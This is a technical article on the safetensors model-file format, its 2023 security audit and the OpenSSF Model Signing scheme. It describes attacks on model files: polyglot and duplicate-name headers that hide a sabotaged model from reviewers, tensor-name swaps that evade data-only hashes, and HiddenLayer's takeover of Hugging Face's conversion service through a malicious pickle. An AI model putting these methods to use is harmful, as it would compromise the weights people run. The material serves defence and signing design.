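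For each tensor, the loader multiplies the dimensions by the size of one number and compares the result with the length that the offsets imply. For "a", 2 × 32 bits makes 8 bytes, which matches [0,8]. This check prevents a false shape from sending a program beyond the tensor's data. The loader also stops if the result is too large for the computer's integer type, because it could otherwise wrap around to a small value that looks harmless. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) reports such an overflow in an earlier version. Some newer types use less than a byte per number, and their total must be a whole number of bytes, so a tensor can hold two 4-bit numbers but not three.

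Numbers within a tensor are little-endian and stored without gaps in row-major order, so a matrix is saved one row after another. PyTorch can hold a tensor in memory in a more scattered arrangement, but the saving software has to pack it first. Hugging Face chose row-major order because it "seems to have won", and required packing because the format's developer had yet to see a use for storing scattered tensors. These rules matter for signing because they allow only one possible byte sequence for a tensor with a given type, shape and contents. The format doesn't restrict the values, which may include infinities and NaN ("not a number").

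The tensors must also cover the whole data section. After sorting them by position, the loader requires the first to start at 0, each of the others to start where the previous one ended, and the last to end where the file ends. Hugging Face requires this to prevent polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once. An attacker could otherwise hide a second file in an unused stretch, where one program would find it and another would not. Missing checks once made such files possible, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

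The same rule forbids overlaps. A small file could otherwise list one stretch of data under thousands of names and fill the computer's memory when a program loaded them all. This also means two names can never share data, so if a model uses one matrix in two places, the file has to store it twice or leave out one of the names.

Duplicate names are forbidden too, although Hugging Face warns that some parsers may not enforce this. JSON parsers differ in which of two duplicate entries they keep, so a reviewer's program and a consumer's program could read different shapes for the same tensor. In version 0.7.0, tensor.rs does not itself check for repeated tensor names. It collects the entries in a hash map, which holds only one value per name.

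A file's creator can put free text in a special entry called `__metadata__`, which maps strings to strings. Hugging Face does not say why it excludes other JSON values, but the restriction means loaders don't have to handle nested data. PyTorch models often have the single item `{"format":"pt"}` there. Some tools for training image models store dozens of settings, and they get around the restriction by converting each setting to JSON and saving the result as a string.

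### Equal weights, different files

A loader that applies these rules rejects many malformed files, but the format is not canonical, so the same tensor can be stored as many different valid files. Removing the two padding spaces from the 72-byte file leaves a valid 70-byte file. Adding `{"format":"pt"}` as metadata lengthens the header to 85 characters and the padding to three spaces, which makes 104 bytes in all. A writer could also put `shape` before `dtype`, or write the letter "a" as the escape code `\u0061`. Version 0.7.0 loads the same tensor from each of these files, but each has a different SHA-256 digest. Hugging Face says it may stop accepting unusual spellings of numbers and strings, but only for safety reasons.

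The order of tensors in the data section can also vary. The library currently sorts them by number type and then by name. According to a comment in the safetensors code, earlier versions may have sorted by name alone or used any order. Old and new versions of the library can therefore arrange the same data differently if a model mixes F32 and BF16 tensors.

Within one version of the library, tensors are always written in the same order, because no two share a name and the sort therefore has no ties, but the order of metadata items can vary. In issue 584 on the project's tracker, *Metadata written in random order*, karl3wm reports saving the same 16 metadata items twice with version 0.5.3 and getting two different orders. karl3wm asks for a consistent order so that people can produce identical files. The cause is again a hash map, because Rust's standard hash map arranges its contents using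 a random number. Files whose only metadata is `{"format":"pt"}` are unaffected, since a single item has only one possible order.

The project does not appear to have fixed this. The issue was still open in mid-2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *huggingface/safetensors issues and pull requests*. That October, antimora (2025) proposed switching to a sorted map to end a conflict between versions of another package, and mentioned the fixed order only as a bonus. A maintainer refused to change the library's public interface for that purpose. Version 0.7.0 still writes metadata from a hash map, and dependabot's list of the main changes in version 0.8.0, from June 2026, does not include a fix. A producer who needs identical files can use karl3wm's workaround, which is to write them directly from the format's description, without the library.

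A re-saved copy of a signed model can therefore fail the signature check even if every weight is the same. Metadata is particularly easy to lose. One user complained in the project's tracker that the `format` item disappeared after re-saving. It is best to keep the producer's original file alongside any re-saved copy.

### Hashing only the data section

One way to avoid false alarms is to leave the header out of the hash. The add-on sd-webui-additional-networks, which lets an image-generation program use extra sets of weights, has done this. Its code reads N from the first eight bytes, jumps to position 8 + N and computes the SHA-256 digest of the rest of the file. Users can then edit a model's description in the metadata and the program will still recognise the model. The digest works well as an index key.

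An older hash from the same add-on covers much less of the file. It reads 64 kilobytes, starting one megabyte into the file, and keeps only the first eight hexadecimal digits of the digest. Someone could replace all the weights outside that window without changing the hash. If a file is shorter than one megabyte, the code hashes nothing, so every such file gets the same value.

Even the full data-section hash is unsafe as a basis for a signature, because the numbers mean nothing without the header. Take a file with two tensors of the same type and shape:

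```
{"a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]},
 "b":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[8,16]}}
```

If an attacker swaps the tensor names "a" and "b" in the header, a program that asks for "a" receives the numbers that belong to "b". The file is still valid, and a hash of the data section stays the same because the swap only changes the header.

Real models contain many such pairs. The file that iankronquist examined includes `model.embed_tokens.weight`, which turns each piece of input text into a list of numbers, and `lm_head.weight`, which turns the model's final list of numbers into scores for the next piece of text. Both are BF16 tensors of shape [151936,1536]. Unless the two matrices are identical, swapping their names would ruin the model, and a hash of the data alone would not detect the swap.

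An attacker can also relabel a BF16 tensor as F16, another 16-bit type, so that bytes that encoded 1.0 are read as 1.875. Changing a shape from [2,3] to [3,2] also goes unnoticed. It is much easier to break a model this way than to give it a chosen behaviour, because the attacker can only rearrange or reinterpret the numbers already there. But a consumer who relied on the hash would believe the broken model was the producer's own.

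Leaving the header out of the hash does not eliminate false alarms either. If two versions of the library write the same tensors in a different order, the data section and its hash both change.

### A digest of the tensors

A sounder method is to hash the names, types and shapes together with the data, in a form that does not depend on how the file happens to arrange them. One possible scheme, with H for SHA-256 and ‖ for joining byte sequences, goes as follows:

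1. Check the file against the format's rules and reject any repeated name.
2. Sort the tensors by the UTF-8 bytes of their names.
3. For each tensor *i*, hash its data: *dᵢ* = H(dataᵢ).
4. Build a record for each tensor: *rᵢ* = length of name ‖ name ‖ length of dtype ‖ dtype ‖ number of dimensions ‖ each dimension ‖ *dᵢ*.
5. Hash the records of all *k* tensors together: *D* = H(label ‖ *k* ‖ *r₁* ‖ … ‖ *rₖ*).

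Every length, count and dimension is an eight-byte little-endian integer. The label is a fixed text that identifies the scheme and its version, so nobody can pass off a signature on *D* as a signature on something else. In the 72-byte file, the record for "a" is 8 + 1 + 8 + 3 + 8 + 8 + 32 = 68 bytes.

The lengths prevent the mistake in Amazon's first request-signing scheme, where a name and the value after it could run together. A program can tell from the records exactly where each field ends, so two different lists of tensors never produce the same input to the last hash. Two models that differ in a name, type, shape or single bit of data can have the same *D* only if someone has found a collision in SHA-256. The header's spacing, the order of its entries and the position of each tensor don't affect *D*.

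The scheme also works when a producer splits a large model across several files, because the producer can treat the tensors in all the files as one list. A consumer who has the signed list of records can check one tensor without reading the others. As defined, *D* does not cover metadata. If the loading software uses any metadata, the producer should add the metadata items to the final hash, sorted and with their lengths.

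However, the consumer has to parse the header before checking the signature, the same order that made SAML vulnerable. The risk is smaller with safetensors because the header is simple, but the rule on duplicate names shows that two parsers can still disagree. The program that computes *D* should therefore pass the tensors it parsed to the model rather than let a second parser open the file. The format's documentation doesn't define such a digest, so the producer and consumer would also have to agree on one.

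Signing the exact bytes remains the safer choice for a release. A producer can also sign a tensor-level digest, which is useful for checking whether a re-saved copy still has the producer's weights.

### Where a signature could go

The safetensors format has no field for a signature, and its rules leave few places to put one. Bytes added after the last tensor make the file invalid. A producer could store the signature as an extra tensor of plain bytes, but software that expects a particular set of tensors might reject the extra one.

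The metadata can hold a signature as text, but a signature cannot cover the bytes that store it. The consumer's program would have to blank out those bytes before checking the signature, using a rule that both sides know. Signing *D* instead would avoid this, because *D* leaves out the metadata, or can leave out only the signature entry. A detached signature is simpler and requires no change to the format.

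### Compared with pickle

The pickle column below describes a modern checkpoint, which PyTorch writes as an uncompressed zip archive.

| | PyTorch checkpoint (pickle) | safetensors |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution on loading | Possible, because the pickle can call functions; a restricted loader limits which ones | The format has no instructions to run |
| Reading the header alone | Names and shapes are in the pickle, so a program has to interpret it | Read 8 bytes, then N bytes of JSON |
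| Partial loading | Tensor data is in separate entries, but the pickle says which is which | Any tensor, or part of one, straight from its offsets |
| Repeatable output | Varies with dictionary order, shared objects and the file's name | Same bytes from the same library version if there is at most one metadata item |
| Room for a signature | No standard field, though a zip archive can hold extra entries | No field, and no bytes allowed after the data |

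Partial loading matters most for models that run on several processors at once. Hugging Face's *Safetensors* gives examples in which a program loads only some of a matrix's columns. The format's developers cut the time to load BLOOM, a large language model, on eight graphics processors from ten minutes to 45 seconds. Checking signatures on such a system is a problem, however, because computing a digest of the whole file requires reading all of it.

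Formats without executable code existed before safetensors. Hugging Face compares several of them, in what its developer calls a "very personal and probably biased view". Protobuf, which the ONNX model format uses, limits files to two gigabytes. The zipped format of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, is vulnerable to zip bombs, small archives that expand to an enormous size. HDF5, an older scientific format, would be a good fit apart from its history of memory errors and the size of its library. That library has about 210,000 lines of code, while safetensors had roughly 400 at the time of the comparison. Safetensors has since grown, and in version 0.7.0 tensor.rs alone has nearly 900 lines before its tests, still few enough for one person to read.

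### The move to the PyTorch Foundation

On 8 April 2026 Hugging Face announced that safetensors had joined the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. PyTorch dates the contribution to March. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository and is responsible for governance. Hugging Face still employs the two core maintainers, who sit on the technical steering committee and run the project from day to day. People from other companies can now become maintainers through a documented process. The move did not change the format, so existing files and their signatures remain valid.

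The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) credits the move with minimizing security risks "associated with model architectures and execution". That claim is too broad because safetensors keeps code out of the weights file, but other files in a model's repository can still contain it. The second fake model from the account that JFrog caught had its payload in ordinary Python code.

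PyTorch's planned use of safetensors would matter more than the change of ownership, because many people save their models in whatever format `torch.save` produces. PyTorch had not carried out this plan by May 2026, when its *Serialization semantics* (2026) still listed pickle as the default for saving and loading.

The rest of the published roadmap is mainly about speed and new number types. The maintainers plan to load tensors directly onto graphics processors and to let each processor in a group fetch only the weights it needs. They also plan to formally support several compressed number formats, including integers smaller than a byte. The roadmap does not include signatures or repeatable output.

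## The 2023 security audit of safetensors, and what it left open

Several of the safetensors rules date from a security audit in the spring of 2023. Before then, Hugging Face's documentation described the header and the data section but had no rule against gaps or duplicate names. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the library because EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the image-model company Stability AI wanted to make safetensors their default format.

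Two consultants spent a week on the review in March. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, none of high severity. Three are medium, three low, three informational and one undetermined. In April the auditors checked Hugging Face's fixes and counted nine findings as resolved.

| | Finding | Severity | What Hugging Face did |
|---|---|---|---|
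| 1 | The loader does not compare the tensors' positions with the size of the file | Medium | Made the loader reject extra data |
| 2 | The calculation of a tensor's size can overflow | Medium | Added a check |
| 3 | The loader accepts tensors that hold no data | Informational | Forbade them, then allowed them again |
| 4 | A program can ask for a part of a tensor that does not exist | Low | Added a check |
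| 5 | The project has too few tests with hostile files | Medium | Added tests |
| 6 | Saving could crash on malformed metadata | Informational | Removed the cause |
| 7 | JSON parsers disagree about duplicate names | Low | Improved the documentation |
| 8 | The program that converts pickle files can run an attacker's code | Undetermined | Added a warning |
| 9 | The Python package accepts outdated versions of other packages | Low | Set version limits |
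| 10 | The loader does not check for infinities and NaN | Informational | Documented this |

Finding 3 stayed open because PyTorch itself saves tensors with no data, and banning them would have made models that contain them unreadable. For findings 7, 8 and 10, "resolved" mostly meant that Hugging Face had told people about the problem rather than repaired the code.

EleutherAI announced that the audit had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. This matches the auditors' findings on the loader, but the announcement omits finding 8, which concerns code execution in the project's own conversion program. The auditors also warn against treating the results of a time-limited review as a complete list of flaws. The library has grown a good deal since, and the audit does not cover newer parts such as number types smaller than a byte.

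### A file that is valid in two formats

The version the auditors reviewed checked that each tensor began where the previous one ended, but not that the last one ended at the end of the file. Anyone could add data after it. Programs that open ZIP archives look for the table of contents at the end of a file and accept other data before the archive, so a safetensors file with a ZIP archive attached is valid in both formats.

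Keras's own model format is a ZIP archive. One file could therefore hold a harmless model in safetensors and a backdoored one in Keras, and the software that opened the file would determine which model ran. Dahlgren and colleagues built examples that combine safetensors with four other formats. They published their report as a file that is both a PDF and a ZIP archive containing the examples.

A signature does not help here. It covers every byte of both models, so it is valid whichever one the consumer's software loads.

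The loader now rejects extra data, and the tests in safetensors 0.7.0 include a file with text added after the last tensor. An attacker can still make a polyglot file, although Hugging Face writes that the rule against gaps "prevents the creation of polyglot files". The format puts no limits on a tensor's values, so the attacker can declare an extra tensor of plain bytes at the end of the data section and store a ZIP archive in it. The header then accounts for every byte, and a ZIP program still finds the archive at the end of the file. However, the rule forces the attacker to list the extra tensor in the header, where a reviewer who knows the model's design can spot it.

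An attacker can also use the start of the file, choosing a header length whose eight bytes match the opening of another format. The header's size limit of 100 million bytes blocks many of these attempts. For example, the characters `%PDF-1.4`, which open many PDF files, would mean a header of almost four quintillion bytes. But the four bytes that open most ZIP archives, followed by four zero bytes, would mean a header of about 67 million bytes, which is within the limit.

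Many formats reduce this kind of confusion by starting every file with the same few bytes, such as the letters PK in a ZIP archive. Programmers call these bytes a file signature, or magic bytes. Unlike a cryptographic signature, they involve no key. Anyone can copy them, and they only help software recognise the format. The auditors recommended that Hugging Face add such bytes to safetensors.

PyTorch's pickle-based formats have the same weakness. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) announced a tool that can find or create files that are valid in more than one of these formats.

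### A header that two programs read differently

Finding 7 is a parser differential within a single format, JSON. The JSON standard does not settle what a program should do when a name occurs twice. *duplicate names in json* explains that Python's built-in parser keeps the last value because it collects all the pairs in a list and then turns the list into a dictionary, where a later value replaces an earlier one. A popular Go parser keeps the first value.

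Suppose a data section holds the numbers 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0, and the header lists each of two tensors twice:

```
{"a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]},
 "b":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[8,16]},
 "a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[8,16]},
 "b":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}
```

A program that keeps the first entry for each name loads 1.0 and 2.0 as "a", while one that keeps the last loads 3.0 and 4.0. The file satisfies the rules about gaps and overlaps either way, because the two tensors cover the data section exactly in both readings.

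An attacker could use this to hide a sabotaged model. The file would contain two matrices of the same shape, one clean and one sabotaged. The header would first list the clean matrix under the name the model uses and the sabotaged one under a name it ignores, then repeat both names with the positions swapped. A reviewer whose parser keeps the first entry for each name would test the clean matrix, while a consumer whose parser keeps the last would run the sabotaged one.

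The producer and the consumer could both verify the producer's signature on this file and still run different models, because a signature fixes the bytes but not how a program reads them. An outsider cannot create this mismatch in a file that is already signed, because changing the header breaks the signature. The attacker has to be the producer, hold the producer's key, or supply the file that the producer signs. A company that signs a model trained by a contractor is exposed to the last of these.

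Dahlgren and colleagues write that Hugging Face's own loader rejects duplicate names. This is probably wrong for tensor names, at least in version 0.7.0. The loader uses serde, a Rust library, to fill its hash map of tensors. Snix's *Module maps_duplicate_key_is_error*, the documentation of an add-on for serde, explains that serde by default keeps the last value when a map has duplicate names. A comment in the issue tracker of Lix, a package manager, reports the same about serde's JSON parser. The loader would therefore accept the header above and swap the two tensors without an error.

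A producer can protect against this by checking for duplicate names before signing, and a consumer can check before loading. The check has to look at the header's text or the full list of pairs, because a parser drops the duplicates when it builds its map.

Programs can also differ in which file they open. The Hugging Face repository *Benign SafeTensors Security PoC* contains `model.safetensors` and two other safetensors files. A setting in the repository makes Hugging Face's Transformers library load the other two, while a scanner may check only the file with the usual name. All three files are valid, and a signature over the whole repository would also be valid. The demonstration is harmless and uses a toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens, but a reviewer could miss a real model's weights in the same way.

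### Recommendations that Hugging Face did not follow

The auditors' most far-reaching advice was to replace the JSON header with a custom binary one, described in a language such as Kaitai Struct so that a tool could generate matching parsers for many programming languages. They also recommended adding magic bytes and a version number, preferably before the format spread further.

Hugging Face has adopted none of the three. In mid-2026 a safetensors file still began with the length of a JSON header. The format's developer calls the choice of JSON "pretty arbitrary" but defends it by saying that people can read it and that parsing it takes far less time than loading the tensors. Both points are fair, but neither addresses the auditors' objection that different JSON parsers can interpret the same input differently.

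The rule that the header must begin with an opening brace could partly make up for the missing magic bytes, because every file would then have the same ninth byte, but the library does not enforce the rule.

Safetensors files have no version number, so a program reading one cannot tell which version of the rules its producer followed. This matters because the documentation says the format may later stop accepting unusual JSON. *Transposing tensor files* (mmapped.blog, 2024), which is otherwise favorable to the simple layout, proposes a variant that starts with magic bytes and a version number. The variant also moves the header to the end so that a program can write the file in one pass.

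The format has become harder to change. In its announcement, EleutherAI promised a version 1.0 of the library "in the near future", but PyPI, the Python Package Index, listed version 0.8.0 in June 2026. When safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation that April, Hugging Face assured users there would be no breaking changes.

### Flaws in other parsers

The format's rules protect users only if their software enforces them. Some third-party safetensors loaders skip checks that Hugging Face's loader makes.

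*safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* describes a flaw in a loader written in C. The header of the 75-byte test file declares a tensor of a million 32-bit numbers, which needs four million bytes, but the offsets cover only four bytes. The loader has a function that would catch the mismatch but never calls it when loading a file. A program that relies on the declared shape then reads past the end of the data.

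The report is convincing because it names the exact version and includes a program that reproduces the error. The researcher also acknowledges that the flaw lets a program read memory it shouldn't but does not by itself let an attacker run code, and that they found no real software that uses this new C interface.

*fastsafetensors header DoS* reports a milder problem in fastsafetensors, a loader that some programs that serve language models can use. A file of about 80 bytes with an invalid number type stops the loader with an unhandled error. A loader should refuse such a file anyway, so the damage is limited to software that crashes instead of reporting the fault and continuing.

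These are faults in particular programs, and their programmers can fix them without changing the format. *Vulnerability Report* criticizes the format itself, which caps the header's size in bytes but not its number of entries. It describes a safetensors file that is slow to load because it contains 100,000 dummy tensors. Since the format allows tensors with no data, each entry can be as short as about 57 bytes, so 100,000 of them take up only about 6 MB. The 100 MB limit leaves room for more than 1.5 million. An attacker could use such files to waste a server's processing time, particularly on a site that opens every upload, but an ordinary computer should process a few megabytes of JSON quickly. A loader can also set its own limit on the number of tensors.

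All three reports come from pages on Hugging Face where the finders published their own test files. The finders submitted at least the first two to huntr, a site that pays for such discoveries. For comparison, OSV's *CVE-2026-47750* (2026) records a memory overflow in stable-diffusion.cpp, an image-generation program with its own reader for pickle checkpoints, and rates it 7.8 out of 10. Independent parsers of either format can have memory errors, but a safetensors parser has much less to get wrong because it does not have to imitate the pickle machine.

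### Converting pickle files

Much of the remaining danger comes from converting old pickle checkpoints to safetensors. A conversion program has to load the pickle to identify its tensors, so any malicious code in the file runs on the machine doing the conversion.

The project's `convert.py` program loaded files with PyTorch's unrestricted loader. Dahlgren and colleagues left the severity of this problem, finding 8, undetermined because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the program on its site, or with what protection. They recommended adding a warning at first, and later either switching to PyTorch's restricted loader or removing the program. Hugging Face added a warning that users have to confirm.

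The restricted loader would have blocked most attacks, but not all. Besides the flaw Zhou found in 2025, Cybersecurity Help's *Buffer overflow in PyTorch* (2026) describes another from January 2026, in which a malicious checkpoint corrupts the loader's memory and may let an attacker run code.

Hugging Face ran `convert.py` on its site as a public service. Anyone could enter the name of any public repository, and an official account called SFconvertbot would send the owner a pull request (a proposed change that the owner can accept or refuse) with a safetensors copy of the model. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could take over the service with a malicious model. Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024) names the researchers as Eoin Wickens and Kasimir Schulz.

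According to HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, the service still used the unrestricted loader ten months after the auditors marked the finding as resolved. The researchers added code to the pickle of AlexNet, an old image-recognition model. At first the conversion failed, because `convert.py` stops if the old and new files differ in size by more than 1%. They then had the pickle replace the size-comparison function with a harmless one. This worked because the pickle's code runs inside the conversion program and can alter it.

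The live service converted their model and opened a pull request. A second test showed that code in a model could contact an outside server. The program's source code showed that the bot's access token was in the same environment, so an attacker could have stolen it and used it to open pull requests containing altered models on any repository in the bot's name. The researchers did not take the token. On a copy of the set-up, they showed that an attacker's changes could persist after the first conversion and affect models that other people submitted.

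HiddenLayer sells protection for AI models and has an interest in alarming its readers, but the attack was simple and the researchers ran its main steps on the real service. They did not show that anyone had used it maliciously. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and the owners who accepted them included Google and Microsoft. One Google image model with a file from the bot had 3.8 million downloads in a month, and HiddenLayer saw no sign of tampering in it.

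HiddenLayer says it contacted Hugging Face before publication so that the company could shut the service down or add safeguards, but does not report what Hugging Face did in response.

### Who can sign a converted file

Converting a pickle file to safetensors changes its bytes, so the producer's signature on the pickle does not cover the converted file. The size check in `convert.py` is no substitute for a signature, since an attacker can replace every weight without changing the file's size.

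The producer is the best person to sign, because they can save the model as safetensors while it is still in memory, or from a checkpoint that has never left their machines. A producer who accepts a pull request from a conversion service and then signs the repository takes a bigger risk, because the signature presents the service's output as the producer's own. Before signing, the producer should load the original and converted files on an isolated machine and compare them tensor by tensor.

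If the producer is no longer around, the converter can sign a narrower attestation that it used a specific version of a program to convert a pickle with one digest into a safetensors file with another. The consumer then checks the producer's signature on the pickle and the converter's signature on the attestation, and has to trust both parties. The same arrangement suits quantization, which is also a kind of conversion.

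The converter must keep its signing key off the machine that loads the pickles. In the service that HiddenLayer studied, a key stored next to the bot's token would have been just as easy to steal, and the thief could have signed any model as a faithful conversion. The converter should also check the producer's signature on each pickle before loading it.

If the file has at most one metadata item, someone other than the converter can check the conversion by repeating it on an isolated machine with the same version of the library and comparing the two digests. If the digests match, an attacker could only have tampered with the file by corrupting both conversions in the same way. A malicious pickle could do that, because it runs in both, so the comparison is only useful when the pickle comes from a producer the consumer trusts.

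## The OpenSSF Model Signing format, step by step

A safetensors file has no field for a signature, and most releases contain several files anyway, so OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) stores one signature for the whole release in a separate file. OMS began as a software library, model-signing, which people from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer developed over about a year in a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version on 4 April 2025. On 25 June the group published the signature format as a specification that other programs can implement. The announcement, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), also credits contributors from Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft.

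An OMS signature is a JSON file with four layers, one inside another:

```
Sigstore bundle          what the consumer needs to check the signature
  DSSE envelope          the signature itself
    in-toto statement    one digest for the whole model
      manifest           the path and digest of each file
```

### Hashing the files

For example, a model might be stored in a folder called `demo-model` with three files. `config.json` holds the settings, `model.safetensors` holds the weights, and `tokenizer.json` holds the rules for splitting text into the pieces that the model reads. The library computes a SHA-256 digest of each file and records it with the file's path in a list called the manifest.

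If a producer instead signed each file separately, users could mix and match signed files, as Red Hat points out in *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). A signed manifest prevents this. Red Hat also argues against signing a model as one large block, on the mistaken ground that checking it would mean loading everything into memory. A hash function can take its input in pieces, and model-signing by default reads about a megabyte at a time.

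Large files take longer to hash, however. By default the library makes one digest per file, so a single large file occupies one processor core while the others are idle. The producer can instead split files into shards, which different cores hash at the same time. According to the source code in Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, a shard is 1,000,000,000 bytes unless the producer sets another size. A 14.5-gigabyte file gives 14 full shards and one half that size, so the manifest lists 15 digests for it instead of one.

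The producer can also replace SHA-256 with the hash functions BLAKE2 or BLAKE3. BLAKE3 can spread the work on one file across several cores by itself, so the library ignores the shard setting when a producer selects BLAKE3. The library added BLAKE3 support in version 1.1.0, so consumers with an older version cannot check a signature that uses it. The library doesn't yet use graphics processors for hashing or hash individual tensors, which the tensor-level digest described earlier would require.

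The library stops with an error when it finds a symbolic link in the folder, unless the user allows links. A symbolic link is an entry that points to a file stored elsewhere, and that file may differ between machines. Consumers are likely to see this error because Hugging Face's download software normally keeps files in a shared store and fills the model's folder with links to them.

The library skips files that belong to git, the version-control system that hubs use, and the producer can exclude others, such as a README. The library must also exclude the signature file, which does not exist yet when hashing starts. Since version 1.1.0, the signature records which paths the producer excluded, and the consumer's software skips them automatically. An attacker cannot add a path to this record because it is part of the signed data, but the signature does not protect files at excluded paths.

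### From manifest to statement

The manifest goes into an in-toto statement, a general format for claims about software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields. `_type` identifies the version of the format, `subject` lists the artifacts that the claim is about, `predicateType` names the kind of claim, and `predicate` contains the claim itself. For the example model, the statement looks like this, with R, C, M and T in place of 64-character digests:

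```
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "demo-model", "digest": {"sha256": "R"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "https://model_signing/signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": {
      "method": "files", "hash_type": "sha256",
      "allow_symlinks": false,
      "ignore_paths": ["model.sig", ".git", ...]
    },
    "resources": [
      {"name": "config.json", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "C"},
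      {"name": "model.safetensors", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "M"},
      {"name": "tokenizer.json", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "T"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The single subject is the whole model. Its digest R, called the root digest, is the SHA-256 digest of C, M and T joined in the order of the files' paths.

Descriptions of OMS differ on where the signed files are listed. The library's own documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing*, puts the model's components in the predicate. The README in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still describes the subjects as a list of pairs of file path and digest, and Red Hat's article also puts the files there. Both are out of date. Sigstore's *Releases* records a new format for the signed data in version 0.3.0, before the first stable release.

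The experimental 2024 code change *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects* shows why the root digest's position matters. In-toto subjects are separate artifacts, and a general-purpose in-toto tool may check only whether a file's digest appears among them. The code change came with a warning that such a tool could miss a renamed file, a deleted file or two files with swapped names. If somebody swapped the names of `config.json` and `tokenizer.json`, for example, both digests would still be in the list. When the root digest is the only subject, a tool must match the model as a whole or find no match.

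The root digest has two limitations. First, it covers the files' digests but not their paths, so renaming a file leaves it unchanged if the files stay in the same order. An OMS signature also covers the list of paths, so verifying it reveals the change, but the change can't be detected from a document that identifies the model only by its root digest. Second, like any digest built from pieces, the root digest changes with the hashing options.

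### The bytes that the producer signs

The statement is JSON, and OMS signs its exact bytes rather than a canonical form. It uses the Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), which joins the payload, here the statement, to a label for its type:

```
PAE(type, payload) =
  "DSSEv1" + " " + len(type) + " " + type + " " + len(payload) + " " + payload
```

PAE stands for pre-authentication encoding. Each length is a number of bytes written in decimal. An example in JFrog's *Prepare Evidence* consists of `DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 394` followed by a space and the statement. The type is 28 bytes long, and the statement is 394 bytes long. The producer signs the whole string.

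The lengths show where the type and the payload end, so different pairs never give the same string. Because the string includes the type, an attacker cannot pass off a signature on an in-toto statement as a signature on another kind of document with the same bytes.

The envelope stores the payload in base64, next to the type and the signature. The consumer's program decodes the payload, builds the same string and checks the signature, and only then parses the JSON. It never canonicalizes the JSON. A hub could re-indent the signature file without invalidating the signature, because the base64 text would decode to the same bytes.

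*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS, seems to recommend the opposite. CoSAI wants producers to put the manifest into canonical form before they sign it. This is compatible with DSSE, since a producer can canonicalize the manifest and then sign the resulting bytes, and the consumer can check the signature without repeating the step. The canonical form also gives the model a single digest that other documents can refer to. OMS gets its root digest by sorting the files and hashing their digests, so spacing differences in the JSON don't affect it.

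Systems that use a digest of JSON as an identifier still need a canonical form. *Canonical Payload Binding* (Mih and Sokolov, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, argues that each such system has restated the same steps with small variations that prevent the systems from working together.

### Keys, certificates and logins

The outermost layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds the material needed to check the signature. OMS uses this layer even when the producer doesn't use Sigstore's services, so signature files have the same structure regardless of the signing method.

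| Method | What the producer signs with | What the bundle adds | What the consumer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | A private key in a file | A hash that identifies the public key | The public key |
| Certificate | A private key that belongs to a certificate | The certificates | A root certificate to trust |
| Hardware token | A key held in a device | As for a key or certificate | As for a key or certificate |
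| Sigstore | A temporary key tied to a login | A short-lived certificate and a log entry | The signer's identity and login provider |

With a bare key, the consumer has to get the public key from somewhere other than the signature file. Otherwise an attacker could replace the model, sign it with a new key and put that key in the signature file. The library supports hardware tokens through PKCS #11, a standard interface to devices that sign data without releasing the private key. An attacker would then have to steal or take control of the device rather than copy a key file.

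Sigstore is the default, and the producer has no key to look after. Signing works as follows:

1. The producer's software creates a new key pair.
2. The producer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and the provider returns a token that names the account.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. It is valid just long enough to sign a model.
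4. The software signs the statement and sends a record of the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.
5. Rekor returns proof that the log contains the entry. The software stores it in the bundle and discards the private key.

Consumers can check the signature years after the certificate has expired, because the log entry shows that the producer signed while it was valid.

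Automated systems can log in too. If a model is signed in GitHub Actions, a service that runs build scripts, the identity in the certificate is the script's address, including its branch. A consumer can therefore accept only models signed by a particular script, rather than by anyone at the company.

This method moves the risk from the key to the account. Someone who takes over the producer's GitHub account can sign as the producer. The log records the signature, but the producer has to monitor the log to notice it, and Sigstore was still developing a program for this when version 1.1.1 was released. The log is also public, so anyone can see who signed and when. Companies that want to avoid this can run a private Sigstore instance.

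The library has no default for whom to trust, so a consumer must name both the signer and the login provider to run the check. Li (2025), in *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, signs a model through GitHub and notes that the check fails if the consumer names Google instead. IBM's *Signature verification* gives `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, from IBM's own login service, as the expected identity for its Granite models.

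### What the verifier does

The consumer's program goes through these steps:

1. It reads the signature file and finds the bundle's verification material.
2. It checks that material against what the consumer supplied. For Sigstore, this means that the certificate comes from Fulcio and has the expected identity and provider, and that the log contains the entry.
3. It decodes the payload, builds the DSSE string and checks the signature.
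4. It parses the statement and confirms that the listed digests produce the root digest.
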